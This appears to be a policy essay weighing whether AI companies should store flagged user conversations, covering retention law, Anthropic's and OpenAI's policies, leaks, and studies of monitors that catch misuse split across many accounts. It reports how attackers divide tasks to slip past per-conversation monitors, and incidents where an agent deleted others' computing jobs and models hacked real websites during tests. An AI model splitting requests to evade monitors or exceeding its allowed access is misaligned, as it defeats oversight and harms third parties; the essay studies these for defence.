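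For other crimes, authorities can order a company to freeze particular records. Parties to the Budapest Convention must be able to do this quickly, for up to 90 days at a time. US agencies can do it by letter, without a judge, for 90 days and then another 90. EU law now allows cross-border preservation orders. A companion directive requires companies active in the EU to name a representative who can legally accept these orders, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. None of these powers can recover a conversation the company has already deleted.

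### DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA must keep records for much longer than AI companies must. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA strand), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists customer interactions as well as screening results among these records. The eight-year minimum comes from 2010 federal guidance, which took it from the time limit for prosecuting certain terrorism offenses.

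The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced one of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote about them in November.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). According to the letter, as reproduced by HEAL Security, records let investigators trace a threat that got past screening, even when no single sequence looked dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a user who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking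 prompts. But keeping every chat for eight years would be much harder to justify, because most conversations about biology lead to nothing, whereas a DNA order always precedes a physical shipment.

### What the AI incident laws require

New laws on frontier AI (the most powerful models) require companies to report disasters but mostly do not require them to keep prompts. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a developer could complete it without attaching any of the original conversation.

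The threshold is also very high. For misuse by a customer, the law generally requires actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Neither a blocked request for a pathogen nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, would qualify.

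New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours for the ordinary report, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. An earlier version would have required large developers to keep detailed records of safety tests for as long as they offered a model and for five years afterwards, but the final text drops that duty.

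Both states do require developers to keep, for five years, any passage they remove from a published safety document for reasons such as public safety. Such a passage could describe how a safeguard failed, but the rule covers the company's own documents, not its users' chats.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary and helps companies comply with the act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to reconstructing what led to an incident, including the relevant inputs and outputs, and keeping the documentation for at least five years.

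According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential for providers to document relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because warning signs are scattered and easily lost. This supports keeping some ordinary traffic as well as confirmed misuse, but data protection law makes that difficult.

### Data protection law and the pressure to delete

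The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a flagged conversation if the company can connect it to a person. The company may hold only the data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimization) and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation doesn't specify a period, so the company has to choose one and be able to defend it. Scores and labels attached to an account are personal data too, so Anthropic needs a separate reason for keeping classification scores longer than the flagged chats.

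In 2018 the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customer records into a test database after a server fault, then failed to delete the copy. An ethical hacker got into it the following year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Digi could lawfully make the copy for testing, but could not keep it after finishing the tests and correcting the errors. An AI company that copies flagged chats to train a new classifier should expect the same reasoning to apply to the copies.

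Misuse logs may also fall under Article 10, which restricts data about criminal convictions and offenses. A private company may process such data only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it, with safeguards. That authorization can differ between EU countries. A record labeling a named user as a suspected bomb-maker looks very much like offense data. Replacing the label with a code such as "policy category 4" probably wouldn't change that if the team knows what the code means. British law expressly includes allegations, and allows companies to use such data to prevent or detect unlawful acts under certain conditions.

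The GDPR still allows companies to keep evidence. A user's right to have data erased does not apply where the company needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, or where EU or national law requires the company to keep it. The six-month terrorism rule is such a law, but a US preservation duty generally isn't, so a company keeping data under a US duty needs another justification. The exception for legal claims does not allow a company to keep every chat in case somebody sues.

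Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who needs their data for a legal claim can require a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. A banned user in France could use this to stop a company from deleting the messages that led to the ban, if they ask before the deletion date.

The table below compares the rules by material. Where it shows no fixed limit, the GDPR's necessity test still applies to any personal data the regulation covers.

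| Material | Lawful to possess? | Duty to keep | Maximum period | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSAM | No, apart from narrow permissions and defenses | US: one year after a report | US: no fixed limit if kept to prevent child exploitation; EU messaging services: 12 months | As few employees as possible, NCMEC and police |
| Biological instructions | Usually; UK may require a reasonable excuse | None specific to AI chats; eight years for approved DNA suppliers' records | No fixed limit | Staff with a need; export rules may exclude some foreign nationals |
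| Nuclear Restricted Data | Possession alone is not the main offense | None specific to AI chats | No fixed limit | People with government authorization |
| Export-controlled technical data | Yes | None specific to AI chats | No fixed limit | US citizens and permanent residents; others may need a license |
| Malware and stolen passwords | Yes, without criminal intent | Only if an authority orders it | No fixed limit | Staff and security partners with a lawful purpose |
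| Terrorist material | Usually; UK requires a reasonable excuse for practical instructions | EU public hosting services: six months after a required removal | EU: six months, or longer for a pending challenge | People handling the challenge or investigation |

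## The case for keeping the content

The law lets an AI company store most conversations about weapons or malware but seldom requires it to, so a company that wants to keep the text needs its own reason. Anthropic's main reason is that some misuse shows only across many requests. A classifier can correctly judge each conversation harmless and still miss an operation spread over forty conversations and six accounts. If the company discards each conversation after judging it, it has nothing to compare the next one with. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company has to store data long enough to correlate it "across time and accounts".

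OpenAI has resisted Anthropic's solution but accepts its premise. Axios reported that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator might ask either question. The two companies disagree about whether a provider's own staff must be able to read the stored text.

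A provider that keeps no content can still screen a conversation as it happens. The model needs the conversation so far in order to reply, so a real-time classifier can normally read all of it. The provider can't consult the user's earlier conversations or anything from other accounts, so the argument for retention depends on how much serious misuse can be detected only with that content.

### Anthropic's policy of June 2026

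Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers with a zero-data-retention contract. The rule first covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic has since added each new version, most recently Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Covered Models*.

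The policy changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats. It affects organizations with ZDR, whether they use Claude directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. These customers can keep ZDR for older models but must turn on retention wherever they want to use a covered model. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the stored data stays in the provider's environment.

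By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a person can open one only through a controlled path, for example after those systems flag it. Anthropic limits this access to a small set of approved reviewers and records it in the tamper-proof log. After 30 days it deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged the content or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The first exception is narrower on the *Covered Models* page, which limits it to data "subject to a safety investigation". The difference could matter to a customer, because a classifier can flag a conversation that nobody investigates.

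A flag, even a mistaken one, can extend the storage of a record from 30 days to two years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for business customers as for consumers, two years for flagged text and seven years for scores. Under an older schedule, in Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, the company kept potentially violating prompts from business customers for only 90 days.

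Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report, which Axios quoted, that the June policy posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes this, since a company has little reason to invent a rule that drives customers away.

Anthropic has nevertheless relaxed the rule. The June version of its *Covered Models* offered customers no exemption, but eligible customers can now use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, until Anthropic finishes a system that lets them hold the logs themselves. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the word "essential". Presumably Anthropic thinks that a bank whose identity it has checked poses less risk than an unknown developer, and that it can tolerate the gap for a while.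 It has reserved the right to withdraw the exemption.

### How the companies' schedules compare

For an ordinary business customer, Anthropic and OpenAI keep unflagged text for about the same time.

| Service | Unflagged prompts and outputs | Flagged prompts and outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic API, standard terms | 30 days | Up to two years |
| Anthropic covered models, for ZDR customers without an exemption | 30 days | Longer than 30 days |
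| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | Not kept | Not kept, except images flagged as possible CSAM |
| OpenAI API under Safety Retention | Not kept | May be kept and read by staff |

The last row covers OpenAI's right to tell a ZDR customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. This lets OpenAI withdraw ZDR from a particular customer, whereas Anthropic withdraws it from everyone who uses a particular model. OpenAI's approach intrudes on fewer people, but it is weaker against the problem both companies describe, because it keeps only text that a classifier has flagged. If an operation is carefully split into smaller requests, none of them may look suspicious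 enough to be flagged.

Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude as well as to other models. When a customer uses Claude through Google-managed services or Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider is the data processor and its retention terms apply, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Google and Microsoft followed the industry pattern for the models they offered under their own terms in 2025. Google kept prompts and responses from its Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse, and Microsoft could keep those from its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days unless it had approved the customer for an exemption. Either company may have changed its terms since.

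### What else the text is good for

Once a company suspects an operation, it has to work out which accounts are involved and who is behind them. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each apparently with its own tools and way of working. Anthropic compared the clusters' methods and aims and concluded that they were parts of one operation. It linked the suspected Russian espionage operator to a group known as Midnight Blizzard partly through the operator's techniques and choice of targets. Account metadata might show that two accounts shared a device or a payment card, but it would give little indication of what the user was trying to steal.

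Stolen credentials are another reason to keep the content. The ShinyHunters affiliates took AI access keys from the companies they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. To the AI provider, those requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. One way to detect the theft is to compare the traffic with the customer's normal use, which requires some record of that use. The record might not have to include the text, since a sudden change in volume, timing or location could reveal a thief. But a thief who works during office hours at a moderate pace would be hard to spot without knowing what the requests were about.

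Real attempts also help a company improve its detectors. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described an account whose owner seemed unable to build working malware without Claude. The company banned the account and introduced new methods for detecting when users upload, modify or generate malware. It didn't say whether it had trained a classifier on the conversations or had analysts read them and write rules. Either approach would have needed the text, at least briefly.

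More context can also clear people. Someone paid by a company to test its security by attacking its systems may send the same request as a criminal, and the surrounding messages can show a reviewer which of them wrote it. Anthropic says human reviewers still add value by clearing false positives, even as automated review improves. Its record on appeals suggests that a second look often matters. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2026, the equivalent figure was about 11%.

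Finally, stored text lets a company check for harm after a safeguard has failed. Anthropic did this when it scanned 133 million past contractor exchanges, and again after a smaller incident on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, The Next Web reported. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Without logs, Anthropic could only have asked the contractors what they had done.

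Anthropic has also had an incident for which it had no monitoring record. According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

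All of these uses depend on someone looking at the archive. In one set of Anthropic's internal tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. As thezvi points out, Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. The archive made the discovery possible, but for a long time it did not help prevent a repeat. Storing customers' text without analyzing it creates a privacy risk and adds little safety.

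### Cases that took more than one session to see

The most widely cited case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets around the world, and split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the operation by joining evidence from separate sessions.

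In 2025 OpenAI reported a similar pattern, in which people used its models at each step of applying for jobs under false identities. Helping someone write a cover letter or prepare for an interview is an everyday use of a chatbot. As Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, the fraud became visible only across many sequences of requests. In another threat report, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

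A user's whole history does not always reveal a plan. Before a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use this as an example of misuse that no single question exposed. But a hobbyist could have asked the same questions, and a monitor sensitive enough to report the bomber would probably have reported many hobbyists.

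The cases also leave a gap in the argument for the June policy, because they are good evidence for keeping text in general but much weaker evidence that Anthropic also needed the text of business customers who had negotiated ZDR. The September 2026 threat report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none involved Fable or Mythos models. In the rest, attackers used older and less capable Claude models, for which Anthropic already kept most customers' text for at least 30 days. The stolen key is the most relevant case because it shows how a criminal can get into a respectable customer's account, but Anthropic did not disclose whether that customer had ZDR or how it detected the thief.

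### Experiments on single requests and longer histories

Researchers can test the central claim more directly by giving a detector either one request or a history and comparing the results. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues took difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse and had an AI model break each into smaller questions. They did the same with related questions that the safety-trained models answer. A detector then tried to tell the two groups of smaller questions apart. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

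Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, had an AUC of only 0.60 when judging one prompt at a time. Training it on examples of the same kind raised this to 0.76. The researchers then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful prompts. Each simulated user had 10 to 400 past prompts. The system selected up to 30 that the trained classifier had rated most suspicious and gave them together to a model, which judged whether the user was harmful. With the small classifier as the judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but with the larger Llama 3 70B it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model benefited more from the history, so today's much stronger models might benefit even more.

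False alarms rose significantly for every detector the researchers tried when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic, as they often would for a real provider. The researchers also assumed that the provider could trace all of a user's prompts to one account.

Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2026 study. They built an automated attacker that divided hacking exercises among AI agents on separate accounts. A standard monitor that read one agent's conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20% of the divided ones at a similar false-alarm rate. This result is useful for the dispute over ZDR because it shows that the monitor's weakness is in detecting attacks spread across conversations.

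Like a standard monitor, their alternative first scores how suspicious each new request is. It then computes an embedding of the request and groups it with similar requests from all users, keeping the most suspicious entries in each group. If the new request scores high, or if enough moderately suspicious entries have gathered in its group, a language model reads the top entries together and decides whether to refuse the request. This adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

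The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | What the monitor sees | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
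| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor also refused fewer benign conversations than the standard monitor (4.30% versus 9.01%) when both were set to catch 85% of attacks in the larger stream. This is the best experimental support for the claim that more history means fewer false positives.

The improvement is real but limited, and it shrank as the researchers added benign traffic. A large provider handles far more than a hundred innocent conversations for every attack. Even a 1.47% error rate would mean wrongly refusing almost 15,000 conversations per million, so a company would more plausibly use such a monitor to pick cases for review than to block people automatically.

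Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. It flagged their harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because the testers tended to reuse variants of the same attempt on different accounts.

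Other research supports keeping content, but less directly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that read only the latest message with monitors that read everything up to that point. All nine models that ran both versions had a higher AUC with the full history, by between 0.033 and 0.089. But a provider with a ZDR contract can already read an ongoing conversation in full, so this result supports better real-time classifiers as much as it supports an archive. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), monitoring across requests helps only if the monitor can see the history over which someone combines the answers. An archive is therefore less useful when the company can't connect the accounts in it.

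Neither of the designs by Brown and colleagues needs a complete archive for its final judgment. In the 2025 study, 30 prompts per user were enough to produce the gain, and the system kept the most suspicious ones however old they were. When the researchers kept only the most recent prompts, ordinary messages could push out the revealing ones. Anthropic's rule for unflagged text is based on age, so the company stores a great deal of harmless conversation for 30 days and then deletes it along with anything its classifiers overlooked. A company could intrude less by deleting ordinary text sooner and keeping moderately suspicious text longer. But a classifier would then choose what to keep by judging each exchange on its own, and the case for retention is that such judgments miss things.

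### The missing count

Critics of retention can fairly object that companies ask customers to give up privacy without saying how often this catches anyone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* comes closest to an answer. It says Anthropic has seen people use compromised accounts to attack the account holder's own systems, staff or customers, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an exact number.

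Secrecy explains part of this, since a detailed account of how a company found one attacker would help others avoid detection. But totals reveal little, and Anthropic already publishes them by detection method for CSAM. For the first half of 2026, it listed 12,614 reports from matching hashes of known images, 2,018 from a classifier that recognizes new ones, and 193 reports of other kinds of child exploitation. It could publish similar totals for cyber and biological misuse.

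The most informative figure would be the number of confirmed serious cases that the company found only by analyzing stored text from more than one conversation, counting only customers who would otherwise have had ZDR. To test whether the text was necessary, the company could rerun its detection on each case using only the real-time classifiers, the scores and the account metadata, and count the cases it would have missed. It should also report how many conversations its reviewers opened and how many of those were innocent. The age of the oldest relevant message in each case would help show whether 30 days is too long or too short.

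The policy could still be useful even if the count were zero after a year, because the harm from a single biological attack could outweigh years of lost privacy, and some attackers may avoid a service that keeps records. But if reviewers had also opened thousands of innocent conversations that year, Anthropic would struggle to keep calling the policy essential.

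## The case for keeping nothing

If a company deletes a conversation, nobody can steal it, no court can order the company to hand it over, employees can't read it out of curiosity, and future managers can't find a new use for it. Customers of a company that keeps the text have to trust its promise to guard it for as long as the text exists. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, points out that promising not to train on a hospital's or a bank's data is different from promising never to hold it.

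Keeping nothing rules out the detection across conversations that Anthropic says it needs. Whether that loss is justified depends on what the store would contain, whom it could hurt and how often owners lose control of such stores.

### Most flagged conversations are innocent

Suppose a company handles one billion conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 dangerous conversations and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flagged conversation in 11,000 is dangerous. Nearly all the flags are wrong despite the low error rate because there are ten million innocent conversations for every dangerous one.

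These inputs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The classifier in each row below catches 90% of the dangerous conversations.

| Dangerous conversations per billion | Innocent ones wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Real cases among them | Share that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 1,000,000 | 90 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | About 100,000 | 90 | 1 in 1,100 |
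| 100 | 0.001% | About 10,000 | 90 | 1 in 110 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | About 1,010,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 110 |

If 100 in every billion conversations are dangerous, half of the stored conversations would be dangerous only if the classifier wrongly flagged about one innocent conversation in 11 million. Human reviewers could remove the mistakes, but they would have to read the flagged conversations to find them. At two minutes each, reading a million conversations would take about 17 people working full-time for a year, and privacy advocates object to that reading, among other things.

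Real systems may do much better than 0.1%. When Anthropic scanned its 133 million contractor exchanges, it marked only 62 transcripts as high risk that didn't come from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming, or fewer than 500 per billion exchanges. However, the count excludes any dangerous transcripts the scan missed, and contractors rating a model's answers may not write like the public.

Other Anthropic classifiers have flagged prompts far more readily. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they screened every prompt for certain subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, and diverted or refused whatever they flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they diverted or refused roughly 8% of the tasks in one general set of benchmarks and about 35% of those in another, Agents' Last Exam. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the first set,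 found that weaker substitute models produced about 4% of the output.

Benchmarks contain many more science questions than ordinary traffic does, so these percentages don't measure the error rate for the public. Anthropic's two-year storage applies to breaches of its usage rules, and a diverted question isn't necessarily a breach. But if a company stored everything that such a cautious filter stopped, a working chemist could build up a long, suspicious-looking record without doing anything wrong. If the company kept nothing, the chemist would still lose an answer but would have no record.

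### What different people stand to lose

A law firm often has no right to share the material it would type into Claude. According to Anthropic, many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they want any reviewer to be one of their own staff. Stronger security doesn't solve this problem, because these customers object even to reviewers Anthropic has authorized. A business may also have to notify its customers and update its contracts for each additional vendor that holds the data.

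Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further and says that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That overstates the law, which allows a company to keep personal data for a justified purpose and a limited time. But a bank may well decide that a slightly better model isn't worth an expensive dispute with its regulator.

OpenAI's zero-data-retention controls don't cover people on its free or paid consumer plans, Axios reports, and Anthropic also stores consumer chats. Ordinary users, who have the least power to negotiate, therefore leave the largest record. A privacy advocate would add that a record can change behavior even if nobody opens it. A parent whose son has joined an extremist group might want to ask what the group's slogans mean but decide not to if the question could stay on file for two years.

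Companies can also change what they use the text for. Until 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumer chats and normally deleted them after 30 days. In August 2025 it announced that it would keep them for up to five years and train on them unless users opted out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic to use Claude conversations for AI training unless users opt out* (2025). Anthropic gave notice and applied the change only to new and resumed chats, but the change still shows how quickly a company can extend a 30-day limit to five years when the limit is only company policy.

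A survivor of child sexual abuse can be harmed by the mere existence of another copy of images of the abuse. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), saying that everyone who possesses such images helps aggravate the harm to the victim. The Court was describing criminals, and a company that holds the images to help the police is in a very different position. Still, a survivor can object to the company's copy without showing that it is likely to leak.

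An American company can't act on this objection during the one-year preservation period. The objection is stronger afterwards, when keeping the images is optional, and it also counts against every extra copy, such as one made for a training set. Survivors can also have reasons to want evidence kept. In *Paroline*, a victim sought money from a man who had possessed two images of her, and she could not have brought the claim without proof that he had them.

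A biosecurity researcher worries instead that someone planning an attack could steal the flagged conversations. Almost all of the million in the example would be useless to the thief, but the 90 real ones would be dangerous. The thief would have to find them first, though a language model could do much of the sorting. Once the company's reviewers have confirmed and labeled the 90, the thief no longer needs to search for them. Human review therefore reduces the privacy problem, because the company can delete conversations flagged by mistake, but it makes the information hazard worse.

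A stolen archive would add little for an attacker who could get equally good answers from a freely downloadable model. But a company that withholds these answers from its own users presumably thinks they are hard to get elsewhere, so it can't reasonably treat a stolen collection of them as harmless.

### Three stores that leaked

In January 2025, the security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret access keys and chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company.

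These were ordinary operating logs and had nothing to do with safety. The oldest entries dated from January 6, so less than a month of data was enough to cause a serious exposure. A 30-day deletion rule, like the one Anthropic later adopted for its most capable models, would not have deleted any of it before the exposure. Keeping data for 30 days instead of two years reduces the amount stored to about a twenty-fourth, but that is still a great deal of text for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

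*Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (Jeremiah Fowler, 2025) describes an open database belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean service that generated images, including pornography. The database had no password or encryption and contained 93,485 images and text files. Some of the images appeared to be AI-generated sexual depictions of children, which the service's rules prohibited. The text files recorded users' prompts with links to the resulting images.

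GenNomis stored these files as part of its product, so this was not a safety archive either. Fowler saw no names or other user data, and could not tell how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it. Fowler recommends, among other things, that AI companies have a system for deleting potentially illegal content from their servers. A US company would have to report and preserve apparent CSAM before deleting it, but could otherwise follow this advice.

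Discord, a chat platform, lost control of data kept for safety reasons. According to its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), intruders may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which a contractor had used to review age-related appeals. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than two million such photos. Discord blamed the contractor, 5CA, which denied handling the IDs or being hacked, according to the privacy company Proton.

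The people exposed had contacted the company to appeal a decision, and appeals are one of the main reasons to keep evidence. A passport photo has little use once a reviewer has decided the appeal, so prompt deletion would have limited the damage. Likewise, an AI company that keeps a banned user's chats in case of an appeal could delete them when the appeal ends or the deadline for one passes, instead of waiting two years.

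None of these stores was an archive of flagged AI conversations, so we can't infer from them how often such an archive would leak. A well-run one would have far better protection than an open database. I worry more that somebody would make a copy for testing and forget about it, as the Hungarian provider Digi did. Wiz draws a similar lesson from DeepSeek, arguing that the immediate danger to AI companies often comes from basic mistakes such as leaving a database exposed.

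Employees can abuse stored records without any breach. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of videos of female customers over several months before a colleague noticed. Anthropic's tamper-proof access log should make such abuse much easier to catch, but it can't protect people whose conversations an employee has already read.

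### The order to keep deleted chats

The best evidence for keeping nothing comes from a copyright lawsuit. On May 13, 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*' case against OpenAI ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to Simon Willison, a programmer who published the passage. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan and developers without zero data retention. It also applied to chats that users had deleted.

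The resulting archive had no safety purpose, since the judge had ordered OpenAI to keep the records indefinitely for a dispute about newspaper articles. But some of those records were logs that OpenAI keeps to monitor abuse and normally deletes after 30 days, along with other developer records.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. It still had to keep data from April to September, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts the two sides had agreed on.

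The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to hand over the chats as well as preserve them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the news organizations then asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' own works, but the judge refused to allow it. She reasoned that other chats could also show whether ChatGPT competes with the news, which matters to OpenAI's defense.

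On January 5, 2026, a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order for all 20 million logs. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but found that reducing the sample, removing identifying details and limiting what the plaintiffs could do with the data protected it sufficiently. He also distinguished chatbot users from people whose phones are tapped, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. In March 2026 the first judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

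Removing names protects people only partly, because they often identify themselves in what they write. A chat about a rare illness in a small town may identify the patient even after OpenAI has removed the name.

None of this affected customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. They didn't need to persuade a judge or trust anyone to remove their names. OpenAI may store ChatGPT Enterprise customers' chats, so those customers were spared only because the judge agreed to exclude them.

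A court may still be able to order a provider that retains nothing to start keeping records. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start preserving records of user activity that it had chosen not to log. The data passed briefly through the server's memory, which the court considered enough to justify the order. Every AI provider also holds a prompt in memory while its model answers, so a judge could conceivably order one to start saving prompts. But such an order could cover only future conversations, and customers who learned of it could stop sending prompts.

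### What customers did in 2026

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 after Anthropic made retention compulsory, according to the article in The Batch, which gives no number. Microsoft reacted within a day. Juby Babu of Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on June 10 that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the new terms. They were worried about customer data and confidential information.

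Microsoft nevertheless offers Fable 5 to its own customers in Copilot, its AI assistant, though an administrator has to switch it on. Microsoft warns that when a model requires data retention, the model's provider controls how the data is stored.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Its puzzles are neither personal nor dangerous, but they lose their value if a company can train on them. According to *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider it tests. It calls the puzzles it sends to outside companies "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak.

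The ARC Prize Foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Its *Results* now includes a score of 89.2% for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-2, one of these tests, so the foundation evidently found a way. Until then, a rule meant to make a powerful model safer had made it harder for outsiders to measure its capabilities.

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The temporary exemption for eligible customers came less than three months after the policy began. Customers had also complained about price and the safeguards themselves, Willing notes, so retention may not explain every lost sale.

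These reactions are good evidence that businesses dislike having Anthropic hold their data, but weaker evidence that nobody should hold it. Anthropic says customers generally understood why retention helps security, and that many welcomed a plan to keep the same logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but a bank that already monitors its own staff has little reason to object to logs in principle.

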